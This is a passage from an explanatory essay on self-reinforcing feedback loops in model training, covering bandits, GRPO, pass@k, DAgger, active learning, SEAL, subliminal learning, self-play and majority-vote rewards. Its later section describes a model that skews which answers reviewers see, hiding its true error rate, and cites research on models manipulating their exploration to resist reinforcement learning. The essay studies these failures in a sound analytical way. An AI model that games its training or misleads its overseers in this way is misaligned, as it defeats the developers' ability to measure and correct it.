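*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes the same risk, that a greedy learner tries the best option only once. Researchers measure the loss as regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Here a locked-in learner loses 100 successes in every 1,000 tries for as long as it runs.

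Like the lender, this learner can correct its estimate of an option it overrates but not of one it underrates. Police would have the same problem if they visited two districts once each, found an incident in only one, and from then on always went to the district with more incidents per visit. Dividing incidents by visits would not help, because the other district's rate would stay at zero.

The greedy learner has one advantage over the patrol log, because each failure lowers A's average, whereas a visit that finds nothing leaves the log unchanged. If B's average had been 55 percent when the learner stopped using it, A's average would eventually have dropped below that and the learner would have gone back to B.

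A simple remedy is to pick an option at random in a small share ε of rounds and the one that looks best in the rest. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) calls this method ε-greedy. With ε at 10 percent, a learner that wrongly rates A above B still tries B about 50 times in 1,000 rounds, which is usually enough to reveal the mistake eventually. Once it rates B higher, the random choices lead to about 5 fewer successes per 1,000 rounds.

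Greedy learners can do well without exploration in some settings, including some problems with very many options. This is plausible because an unlucky first try with one option matters less when many others are nearly as good.

### When every answer gets the same score

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on problems with checkable answers, samples several answers to the same question and compares them. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each answer's advantage is

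(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two out of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The question then adds nothing to the part of the update that depends on reward, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The same happens when all eight are correct.

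For a model that answers a question correctly with probability p, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of groups of G answers with no signal as

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of a correct answer | No signal, groups of 8 | No signal, groups of 16 | No signal, groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 60% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | Almost none |
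| 50% | 0.8% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 0.6% |

At a success rate of 1 percent, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. At 99 percent, the lack of signal does little harm because the model has almost nothing left to learn from that question. But it means fewer questions remain useful as the model improves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, recommends tracking the share of groups without signal from the first step, because learning can stop while the usual measures still look fine.

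DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces groups of answers that give no training signal with newly sampled groups, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes. This avoids wasted updates but also concentrates training on questions that the model can already answer some of the time.

A question that the model always fails resembles the abandoned option B, with two differences. A group of answers that all fail does not push the model further from the right answer. Practice on easier questions can also make the model more likely to answer a hard one correctly, because the same model answers every question. Patrols in one district, by contrast, add nothing to another district's log.

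### Why a model's attempts become more alike

The K2 Team's smallest model began to produce very similar attempts, which missing signal does not explain. A likely reason is that training reinforces common successes more often than rare ones.

Suppose a model solves a question by one method 50 percent of the time, by a second method 10 percent of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Both methods earn the same reward. In a simplified policy with one adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, a training step changes each score on average by

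step size × probability of the outcome × (its reward − average reward).

The first method's score rises faster than the second's because the model samples it more often. With small steps, the probabilities change as follows.

| Stage of training | First method | Second method | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Middle | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Late | 96% | 3% | 1% |

Accuracy rises from 60 to 99 percent, while the second method becomes less than a third as common. As in the patrol log, an early lead grows because it brings in more data. Losing the second method does no harm on this question, but it could matter on one that only that method can solve.

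Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) derive a related effect of small samples in *BroRL*. When the sampled tokens earn a positive reward on balance, training lowers the scores of tokens outside the sample, including correct ones. The effect shrinks as the sample grows. In their simulation, some correct tokens lost probability when samples were small, but none did when samples were very large.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of variety in real models using entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possibilities. It compared a small model before and after ProRL, a long run of reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent, and the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Some of this fall is desirable, because correct answers to the same question agree. But the entropy of individual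 tokens rose from 0.44 to 0.52, so a developer who monitored only the tokens would have missed that the answers were converging.

### Better odds or new abilities

Researchers give a model many attempts at each question to find out whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Pass@k is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If its chance of answering a particular question correctly is q on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

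Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model starts with a 10 percent chance of answering each of two questions correctly. After training, it has a 90 percent chance on one and no chance on the other. Its pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 percent, while its pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than the original models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given one attempt per question, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. In one training run, the share of training questions solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The six training algorithms they compared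 gave similar results.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had answered 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt used valid reasoning. They also raised the randomness of the trained model's output to match the original's entropy. This helped a little, but the trained model still fell behind, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

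The best-known reply is ProRL, which Mingjie Liu and others described in 2025. According to Wu and colleagues, several of whom also wrote ProRL, it argues that the pattern appears only in areas where the original model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add a lot elsewhere. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the models up to 16,384 attempts at a question.

On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 percent, but the original and trained models both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. On a task that involved counting legs, the trained model scored 28 percent to the original's 4 with one attempt, but 30 percent to the original's 40 with 1,024. Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the original model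 had not, and failed to solve 175 that the original had. Chance accounts for some of these changes, because a model can easily miss a question that it solves once in thousands of attempts, but chance alone should produce roughly as many gains as losses.

Other studies are more favourable to reinforcement learning. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first narrows the range of questions a model can solve and later widens it. In a 300-step run by Wu and colleagues, however, coverage on two benchmarks rose partway through but ended below its starting point. In *BroRL*, a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps improved again when the number of attempts per question rose from 16 to 512. Its earlier plateau was therefore at least partly due to limited exploration.

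*KARL* (2026) reports stronger gains on tasks that require several rounds of action. Its trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts are few for this comparison, since the original models tested by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

The same result can also support different conclusions. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a small model across 13 checkpoints. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They conclude that the model had the knowledge from the start. That is reasonable for the initial 94.5 percent, but the increase could reflect either new solutions or rare ones becoming more common.

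The difference between a new ability and a more reliable one becomes less clear when a solution has many steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It would solve the whole problem about six times in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90 percent, it solves the problem 35 percent of the time. The model has learned no new steps, but it can now solve a problem that it would almost certainly have failed to solve in 256 attempts before the practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in this way, by improving and combining steps the model can already perform.

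On the single-question tasks that most of these studies use, the evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, though it also adds some new ones. Yue et al. and Wu et al. tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results do not set a limit on what much larger models can gain.

### Learning to recover from mistakes

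Training a system on data it helped generate can also correct errors that better examples would not. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why a system that copies well may still perform badly. The system trains on situations the expert encountered, but its first mistake can put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another.

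If the system makes a mistake with probability ε in the expert's situations, its extra cost over a task of T steps can be as high as

T²ε.

If its error rate is ε in the situations that its own actions lead to, the limit is

uTε,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert then takes over.

For example, suppose a system has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of making its first mistake, and then gets every remaining step wrong. On average, it gets about 5 steps wrong in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200. If it recovers immediately from each mistake, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2.

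Ross and colleagues use a method called DAgger to train systems to recover. The system first learns from the expert's demonstrations, then performs the task itself. The expert labels each situation the system got into with the right action, and the system retrains on all the data collected so far. The system's behaviour thus determines which situations enter the data, but the expert supplies the labels.

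In a racing game where a kart could fall off the track, training on more laps by a human expert did not help, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the system stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., a system trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting free. Systems that trained on their own play eventually learned to get free.

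The benefit depends on being able to recover from mistakes. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task whatever the expert does next, u can be as large as T, and the improved limit is then no better than the original.

### A second learner with the same data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a learner benefits from producing its own data. They trained pairs of agents on Atari games. Only the active agent played, and both agents learned from its experience, using the same method and the same data order. Their networks also started with different random weights, but the agents were otherwise identical. The passive agent usually did far worse, even though the same data had been enough for the active one to learn the game.

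The likely cause is a lack of data on actions the active agent seldom takes. Suppose the usual move is worth 10 points and a rare move is worth 2, but a network estimates the rare move at 12. An active agent makes the rare move, gets a low score and corrects the estimate. A passive agent with the same wrong estimate sees almost no data about the move, so it keeps choosing that move when it plays.

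Several variations support this explanation. The passive agent's relative performance improved as the active agent acted at random more often. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. In another test, the researchers copied a trained agent and let the copy learn only from the original's continued play. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The gap narrowed substantially when 10 to 20 percent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50 percent.

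These agents learned by estimating the value of each action from a limited store of recent experience. A larger store slowed the passive agent's decline but mostly did not prevent it. Language models start with broad pretraining and usually learn in other ways, so the effect may be weaker for them.

### What allows a loop to correct itself

The Atari agent and the greedy learner both take the actions they overrate, and the results reveal the error. A learner can detect that it has underrated an action only if it keeps trying actions that look worse, so continued exploration is one condition for self-correction.

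The other is a reward that matches the true result. Suppose that in the two-option example, a faulty check records 40 percent of A's failures as successes. A then appears to succeed 70 percent of the time. More exploration would only increase the learner's confidence that A is better than B.

A language model trained on mathematics with an accurate answer checker meets the second condition, but it may explore too little to meet the first. In principle, random sampling gives every possible answer some chance of appearing, but a one-in-a-million chance is of little use when training samples only eight answers per question. Sampling more answers helps with questions at the edge of the model's ability. For harder questions, the first correct answer may have to come from another source.

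Cai and colleagues tried this in three rounds of training. In each round, they had the model attempt each question 256 times to find out what it could solve. They then gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 questions it rarely or never solved, and then trained it with ordinary GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

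## Models that select or write their own training data

Cai and colleagues chose the teacher's worked solutions for their effect on the learner, whereas the data in the policing and lending loops were a by-product of decisions people made for other reasons. Developers increasingly let models choose their own training data.

### Ten labels instead of a thousand

Suppose an electronic part fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find the limit to within one degree. She tests a part at 500 degrees. If it works, she tests the next one at 750, and if it fails, at 250. Each result halves the range that could contain the limit, so ten tests narrow it to 1,000/2¹⁰, or just under one degree. If she picked temperatures at random, most tests would fall far from the limit and add nothing, so she would need on the order of a thousand.

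In active learning, the learner picks which examples to label. Price and Zhou (2023) explain in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* that the number of labels such a learner needs to reach error ε on a threshold problem is proportional to log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for a learner given random examples.

The saving depends on the problem. If the part fails only within a narrow band of temperatures, the engineer cannot tell from a success at 500 degrees whether the band is higher or lower, so she has to keep testing until she hits it. *Activized Learning* (2011) treats such intervals as a far subtler case than thresholds. A model that never answers a hard question correctly has a similar problem, because its failures do not indicate how to find the answer. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), exponential savings typically occur only when the kind of rule being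 learned is fairly simple and the labels are not too noisy.

A single wrong label can also permanently send the search into the wrong half of the range. Price and Zhou's algorithm therefore gives less weight to a rule that disagrees with a label, instead of discarding the rule. It also spreads its questions at random over many informative points. If its questions were predictable, an adversary could corrupt the labels at those points, and the learner would learn nothing.

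### A sample chosen to be hard

The engineer's tests cluster around the limit, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of how often parts fail in ordinary use. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) analyse this problem in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. Because the learner picks unusual or difficult examples, its training data no longer represent the population.

For example, suppose a classifier gets 2 percent of 900 easy images wrong and 30 percent of 100 hard ones. Its true error rate is 4.8 percent. If it selects 50 images of each kind for labelling, it will on average get 1 easy image and 15 hard ones wrong, an apparent error rate of 16 percent. The inverse weighting from the policing example corrects the estimate. Each labelled easy image stands for 18 images and each hard one for 2, which gives 18 + 30 = 48 errors per 1,000.

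The weights are slightly more complicated when a learner picks examples one at a time, because the pool shrinks. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N examples, the recommended weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the learner picked that example at that step. If every remaining example was equally likely, the weight is 1. If this one was twice as likely as in an even draw, and the labels cover only a small part of the pool, the weight is about one half.

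The correction works only if every example in the pool has some chance of selection and q does not depend on labels the learner hasn't yet seen. A method that always takes the top-ranked example violates the first condition, but adding a few random picks fixes that.

Removing the bias improved linear regression, but for neural networks it made little difference or slightly worsened the results. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth suggest that two errors had been cancelling out: a large network looks too good on examples it trained on, while a sample full of hard examples makes it look too bad. Murray, Allingham and colleagues tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2022), using networks that overfit less, and the correction did not help them either. It is unclear when the weights improve training, but they are more clearly useful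 for measuring how accurate a finished model is.

### From choosing data to writing it

A language model can get its own training data by selecting existing text, acting in an environment or writing new text, according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026). Selection is already part of pretraining. To build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages, developers had a language model rate pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings to decide which pages to keep. Craw4LLM, a web crawler, uses a similar scorer to decide which links to follow. It got more than 95 percent of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting only 21 percent of the pages. But a page that the scorer wrongly ranks low never enters the data, so training on the rest cannot reveal the mistake.

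Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own training examples. They call the method SEAL and the text the model writes a self-edit. In the main experiment, they tried to get a model to remember the contents of a passage.

1. The model reads a passage and writes five self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from it.
2. For each self-edit, a copy of the model trains on those statements.
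3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the reward.
4. The researchers keep the best self-edit for each of 50 passages, and train the original model to write more like these.

They repeated the second and third steps three times per self-edit to reduce the effect of chance, so one round took 750 small training runs. After two rounds, they tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly when it trained on one passage at a time and when it trained on all 200 together.

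| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model had only 7 billion parameters, yet it learned more from its own text than from GPT-4.1's. But the wording of the request mattered about as much as the training. When the researchers asked the model, before SEAL training, to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing what follows from it, accuracy on single passages was 49.4 percent, higher than SEAL's 47.0 percent. Two rounds of SEAL with that request raised accuracy to 55.6 percent. Across the five requests they tried, training added 2.5 to 11.4 points.

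In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train on visual puzzles. It selected ways to vary the examples, such as rotating or flipping them, and settings such as the learning rate. After training with SEAL, 72.5 percent of its choices (29 of 40) led to a correct answer, compared with 20 percent before. The researchers tested it on eight puzzles they had picked because the model could solve them with the best settings that people had designed.

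### What the reward leaves out

As the model trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. Zweiger and colleagues point out that SEAL does not train for retention. Its reward measures only how well the model learns the current passage, so a self-edit that damages older knowledge can still score highly. The one-step lending rules similarly did not account for what happened to borrowers in later rounds. Zweiger and colleagues suggest lowering the reward when performance on earlier tasks drops.

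Self-edits can also become out of date. The same statements may help one version of the model but not the next, because the next has already learned them or has forgotten something they depend on. The researchers therefore collected new self-edits from the current model in each round.

SEAL has an outside check because people wrote the questions and reference answers. If a self-edit states a wrong date and a question asks for it, the reward falls. But there are only about five questions per passage, so a false statement about anything else may go undetected and be trained into the model. Zweiger and colleagues would like the model to write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, so that people need not supply them. The passage would then be the only outside source, and if the model misinterpreted it, the questions could contain the same mistake.

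The model also controls less of its training than the term "self-adapting" may suggest. In SEAL, the model supplies only data and settings, and a fixed procedure applies them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can learn things from a self-edit that checking every statement in it would miss. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned them.

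Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the original explanation, which depends on the two models starting with the same weights. A very simple model shows the idea. Suppose the student's output for an input x is w·x, and the teacher's is (w + Δ)·x, where Δ is the change that gave the teacher its trait. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of

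(Δ·x)x.

This step's component along Δ is proportional to (Δ·x)², which is never negative. So whatever x is about, copying the teacher never moves the student away from the trait, and usually moves it closer. If the student starts with different weights v, the step depends on (w + Δ − v)·x, and the difference between w and v can easily be larger than Δ.

Tang and colleagues used small Pythia models to test how much the shared start matters. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

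| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is usually much weaker. Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. When the researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent remained in the OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes instead that the student learns an internal direction that has much the same effect as the teacher's instruction. Part of that direction is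 specific to each model, which would also explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

Researchers disagree more about how often the effect would occur in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by restricting the update to a small number of directions. The effect also depended on whether the test used the same opening instruction as the training. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with that instruction but in only 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent before training.

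*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim about LoRA. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student whose weights could all change named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a student trained with the most restricted form of LoRA. But other ways of restricting the update also strengthened transfer. So did more unique data, and with enough of it even unrestricted training passed on the preference. The paper reports each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so its figures show what can happen rather than what usually does. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA.

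A model can even pass on a preference without writing any data. Feng and colleagues describe a method in which a model with a hidden preference selects examples from an existing dataset, and a student trained on that selection acquires the preference. This is similar to the patrol log, where every entry was true and the distortion came from which entries were included. In both cases, reading the items one by one would not reveal the distortion.

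Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences that researchers introduced deliberately, so they do not show how often important traits spread in commercial training. They do suggest that developers who train a model on its own output should test the resulting model's behaviour as well as filter the text. Transfer is strongest when the same model writes the data and learns from it, as in SEAL.

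### How much developers leave to models

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that in nearly all of them the system improves against an automatic signal, while people still audit the outcome and decide what to release. They also cite an essay in which Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's merged code. That figure measures how much code the model writes rather than how many research decisions it makes. In the same essay, Anthropic described choosing which problems matter as the remaining bottleneck. Outsiders know about practice inside such companies only from what the companies publish.

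### Whether agency breaks the comparison

Unlike a patrol model, which has no information about how a department will correct its data, a language model may have read about its developer's methods. If it can also recognise that it is in training, its behaviour could depend on how it expects the developer to update it. In that case, lessons from policing and lending arguably stop applying, because inverse weighting assumes that the developer knows the selection probabilities and that they do not change in response to the correction.

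Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and selects 100 of the 1,000 for people to review. The developer assumes that each answer had a 10 percent chance of selection. If each wrong answer actually had a 2 percent chance and each right answer a 12 percent chance, reviewers see 4 errors in 100 and conclude that the model's error rate is 4 percent, when it is really 20 percent. Weighting the reviewed answers by the assumed 10 percent chance leaves the estimate at 4 percent, because every answer gets the same weight.

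This failure can occur even if the model doesn't understand its training. The loan officer who approved applicants with proof of savings caused the same kind of error, because the bank had no record of why those applicants got loans. In reinforcement learning, developers often know the probabilities better than a bank or police force does, because they can record how likely the model was to produce each token. But they lack data on answers with a probability close to zero.

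The second assumption is the one that agency could affect. If a bank finds that its officers overlook one kind of applicant, it can sample more of them, and the new weights do not change the applicants' finances. A learner that understood the correction could change its behaviour in response, making weights based on its past behaviour wrong. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that models can alter their exploration in ways that resist reinforcement learning, although the researchers had trained them to do this.

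One can argue, however, that selection pressure is enough to produce the failures that matter, and that intention adds little. The greedy learner abandoned the better of two options without any model of its own training. The news recommenders studied by Krueger and colleagues changed their audiences because copying favoured the networks that did so. The owl-loving teacher's instructions did not mention that another model would train on its lists. Chen and colleagues also trace self-confirming loops and collapse to weak checks on a system's output, and observe that self-improvement works best where the check is strongest, as with a proof checker.

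This view accounts for nearly all the evidence so far, and it means developers should look for these failures without waiting for signs of intention. But intention still matters to the remedy. A few random choices are enough to correct the greedy learner because it does not adapt to them. If a learner might adapt, the developer must either use a method that works however the learner responds or stop letting it choose the data. In the example of the 1,000 answers, the developer could draw the 100 at random, which would make the selection probabilities known again.

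If an adversary can choose which labels are wrong, but only in a share η of cases at most, Price and Zhou's method can bring the learner's error down to a fixed multiple of η. The guarantee depends on that limit, and if a model wrote both its own questions and the answers used to mark them, nothing outside the model would keep the share of wrong labels small.

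## Self-play and checkable rewards compared with self-awarded rewards

A model can learn from questions it wrote itself if something outside the model marks the answers. An early example is self-play in board games, where a program plays both sides and learns from the results, so it generates all of its own training data. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go this way. It started with random moves and had only the rules, with no human games to copy. After about 44 million games of chess against itself, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6.

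### How AlphaZero corrects itself

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and gives two outputs: a probability p for each legal move, and the expected result v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, a search uses p and v to explore several hundred continuations and arrives at a better set of move probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

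(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a).

The first part trains the network to predict who will win. The second trains it to suggest the moves the search favored, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

Suppose the network gives a position a v of 0.6, which corresponds to winning 80 percent of games from there. It chooses moves that lead to the position but wins only 40 percent of those games, so the average result is −0.2. Training lowers v, and the network stops choosing those moves. The greedy learner with two options corrected overrated options in the same way. AlphaZero also adds some randomness to its search during self-play, so it sometimes tries moves that it underrates.

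The network's estimate affects how often a position comes up, but the rules determine who won. Each round of games therefore provides the kind of stable signal that Hardt's theorem on retraining requires.

### A model that sets its own coding tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to language models. One model both proposes coding tasks and solves them. To propose a task, it writes a short Python program and an input, and an executor runs the program to get the output. The executor rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on repeated runs. Each task hides the program, the input or the output, and the model must work out the missing part.

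- If the output is hidden, the model has to predict what the program returns.
- If the input is hidden, it has to find one that produces the given output. The executor accepts any input that works.
- If the program is hidden, it has to write one that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The executor tests it on further pairs that the model has not seen.

The model receives a reward for each correct solution and a separate reward for proposing a good task. The reward for a proposal is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves the task, or zero if s is 0 or 1. For example, proposing a task that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This favours tasks with mixed results, which were the only kind that gave GRPO a signal.

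A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained about 10 points on average across coding and mathematics tests after training that used no human-written tasks. The model had already learned from human text and code in pretraining, so the "zero" in the paper's title applies only to the later stage.

The executor can check whether an answer is right, but not whether a task is worth learning, so the model could fill its curriculum with tedious arithmetic that it gets wrong half the time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists curriculum collapse among the risks of self-generated tasks. It also warns that when a model, its task generator and its evaluator all adapt to one another, performance by independent standards may stagnate or decline. In *Absolute Zero*, however, the evaluator is a Python interpreter, which training does not change.

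### What a majority vote rewards

Where no executor can mark the answers, a majority-vote reward gives 1 to each attempt that matches the model's most common answer.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60 percent. In a majority vote among 15 attempts, the wrong answer wins about 79 percent of the time. With more attempts, the wrong answer wins even more often.

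The table shows the effect of training, assuming that each round doubles the odds of the rewarded answer and that the more common answer always wins the vote.

| Round | Correct answers, trained on votes | Average vote reward | Correct answers, trained with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 57% |
| 2 | 14% | 86% | 73% |
| 4 | 4% | 96% | 91% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

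A developer who watched only the reward would see almost the same success in both cases. In this example, the vote rewards the error until the model almost always gives it. This is runaway feedback because the vote depends only on the answers the model already tends to give.

Vote training can still raise average accuracy. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time on 70 questions out of 100, and 40 percent of the time on the other 30. Its average accuracy is 54 percent. If training makes it certain of its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70 percent, because the gains on the 70 questions outweigh the losses on the 30. By this calculation, accuracy cannot rise further, because the original model's most common answers would already have scored 70 percent.

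### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on votes among 32 attempts at each question. They tested it on competition problems outside the training data. At its peak, vote training matched training on true answers and roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on two of three training sets.

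The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 training steps, reached 75 percent of what training on true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed as the vote reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Training on one of the easier sets also led to collapse when it made more than two passes through the data.

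Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to every question, which may be easier to learn than solving hard problems. They tested three ways to prevent this.

- They stopped training at the peak. True answers to 1 percent of the DAPO problems were enough to find it.
- They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels throughout. Training became stable and worked about as well as with fresh votes. The wrong labels remained, but the model could no longer add to them.
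- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data, and did about as well as a model trained on true answers to the full set. They could pick the easy problems without knowing the answers, by looking for those on which the model's attempts mostly agreed.

Vote training also stayed stable on only 30 problems. The researchers suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each, which left no training signal. Any wrong answers that had won the vote by then would remain.

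Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that vote rewards helped only models with extra pretraining in mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter model that they trained on science problems improved at first, but collapsed after 500 steps and ended up answering 0 to every problem. On a problem about preparing a sucrose solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward.

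The outcome also depends on what the model can do beforehand. A small Llama model learned little from votes until Rahman and colleagues trained it on worked reasoning. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before that step improved the results further. But vote training did not work when they followed the same text with training on solutions without the reasoning.

A model can also stop improving without collapsing. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems, using either true answers or votes among the model's own attempts. Agreement among the attempts rose much faster with votes, and accuracy levelled off once agreement reached its limit, at around step 125. Training on votes raised accuracy from 7.5 to 22.1 percent, compared with 62.7 percent for training on true answers. That gap overstates the disadvantage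 of voting, because the model trained on true answers had practised on the test questions. Factoring the model's confidence into the vote and giving less weight to questions with little variety in their answers raised accuracy only to 23.5 percent.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, propose a reward based on the steps of a model's reasoning. At each step of an attempt, they measure which of the competing final answers the model gives the highest probability, and they reward attempts whose steps consistently favor the answer that the attempt reaches. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 68.2 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 67.8 percent for plain vote training and 67.4 percent for a standard method that used true answers. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

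This measure could penalise an attempt that reaches 68.4 in its reasoning but answers 0, as long as some other attempt still answers 68.4. Once every attempt answers 0, there is no competing answer to compare, so each attempt counts as perfectly consistent. The method might therefore slow a collapse, but its consistency score could not show that one had already happened.

### When wrong votes cancel out

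An explanation that treats each question separately cannot account for all the gains from vote training. In an experiment by Zuo and colleagues, vote training raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers on a mathematics benchmark from 66.4 to 85.2 percent. That accuracy would not have changed if the training had only made the model more certain of its most common answer to each question.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes the increase to the model weights that all questions share. Each training step adds up the changes from many questions. In batches of the usual size, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch studied, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update from the whole batch made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

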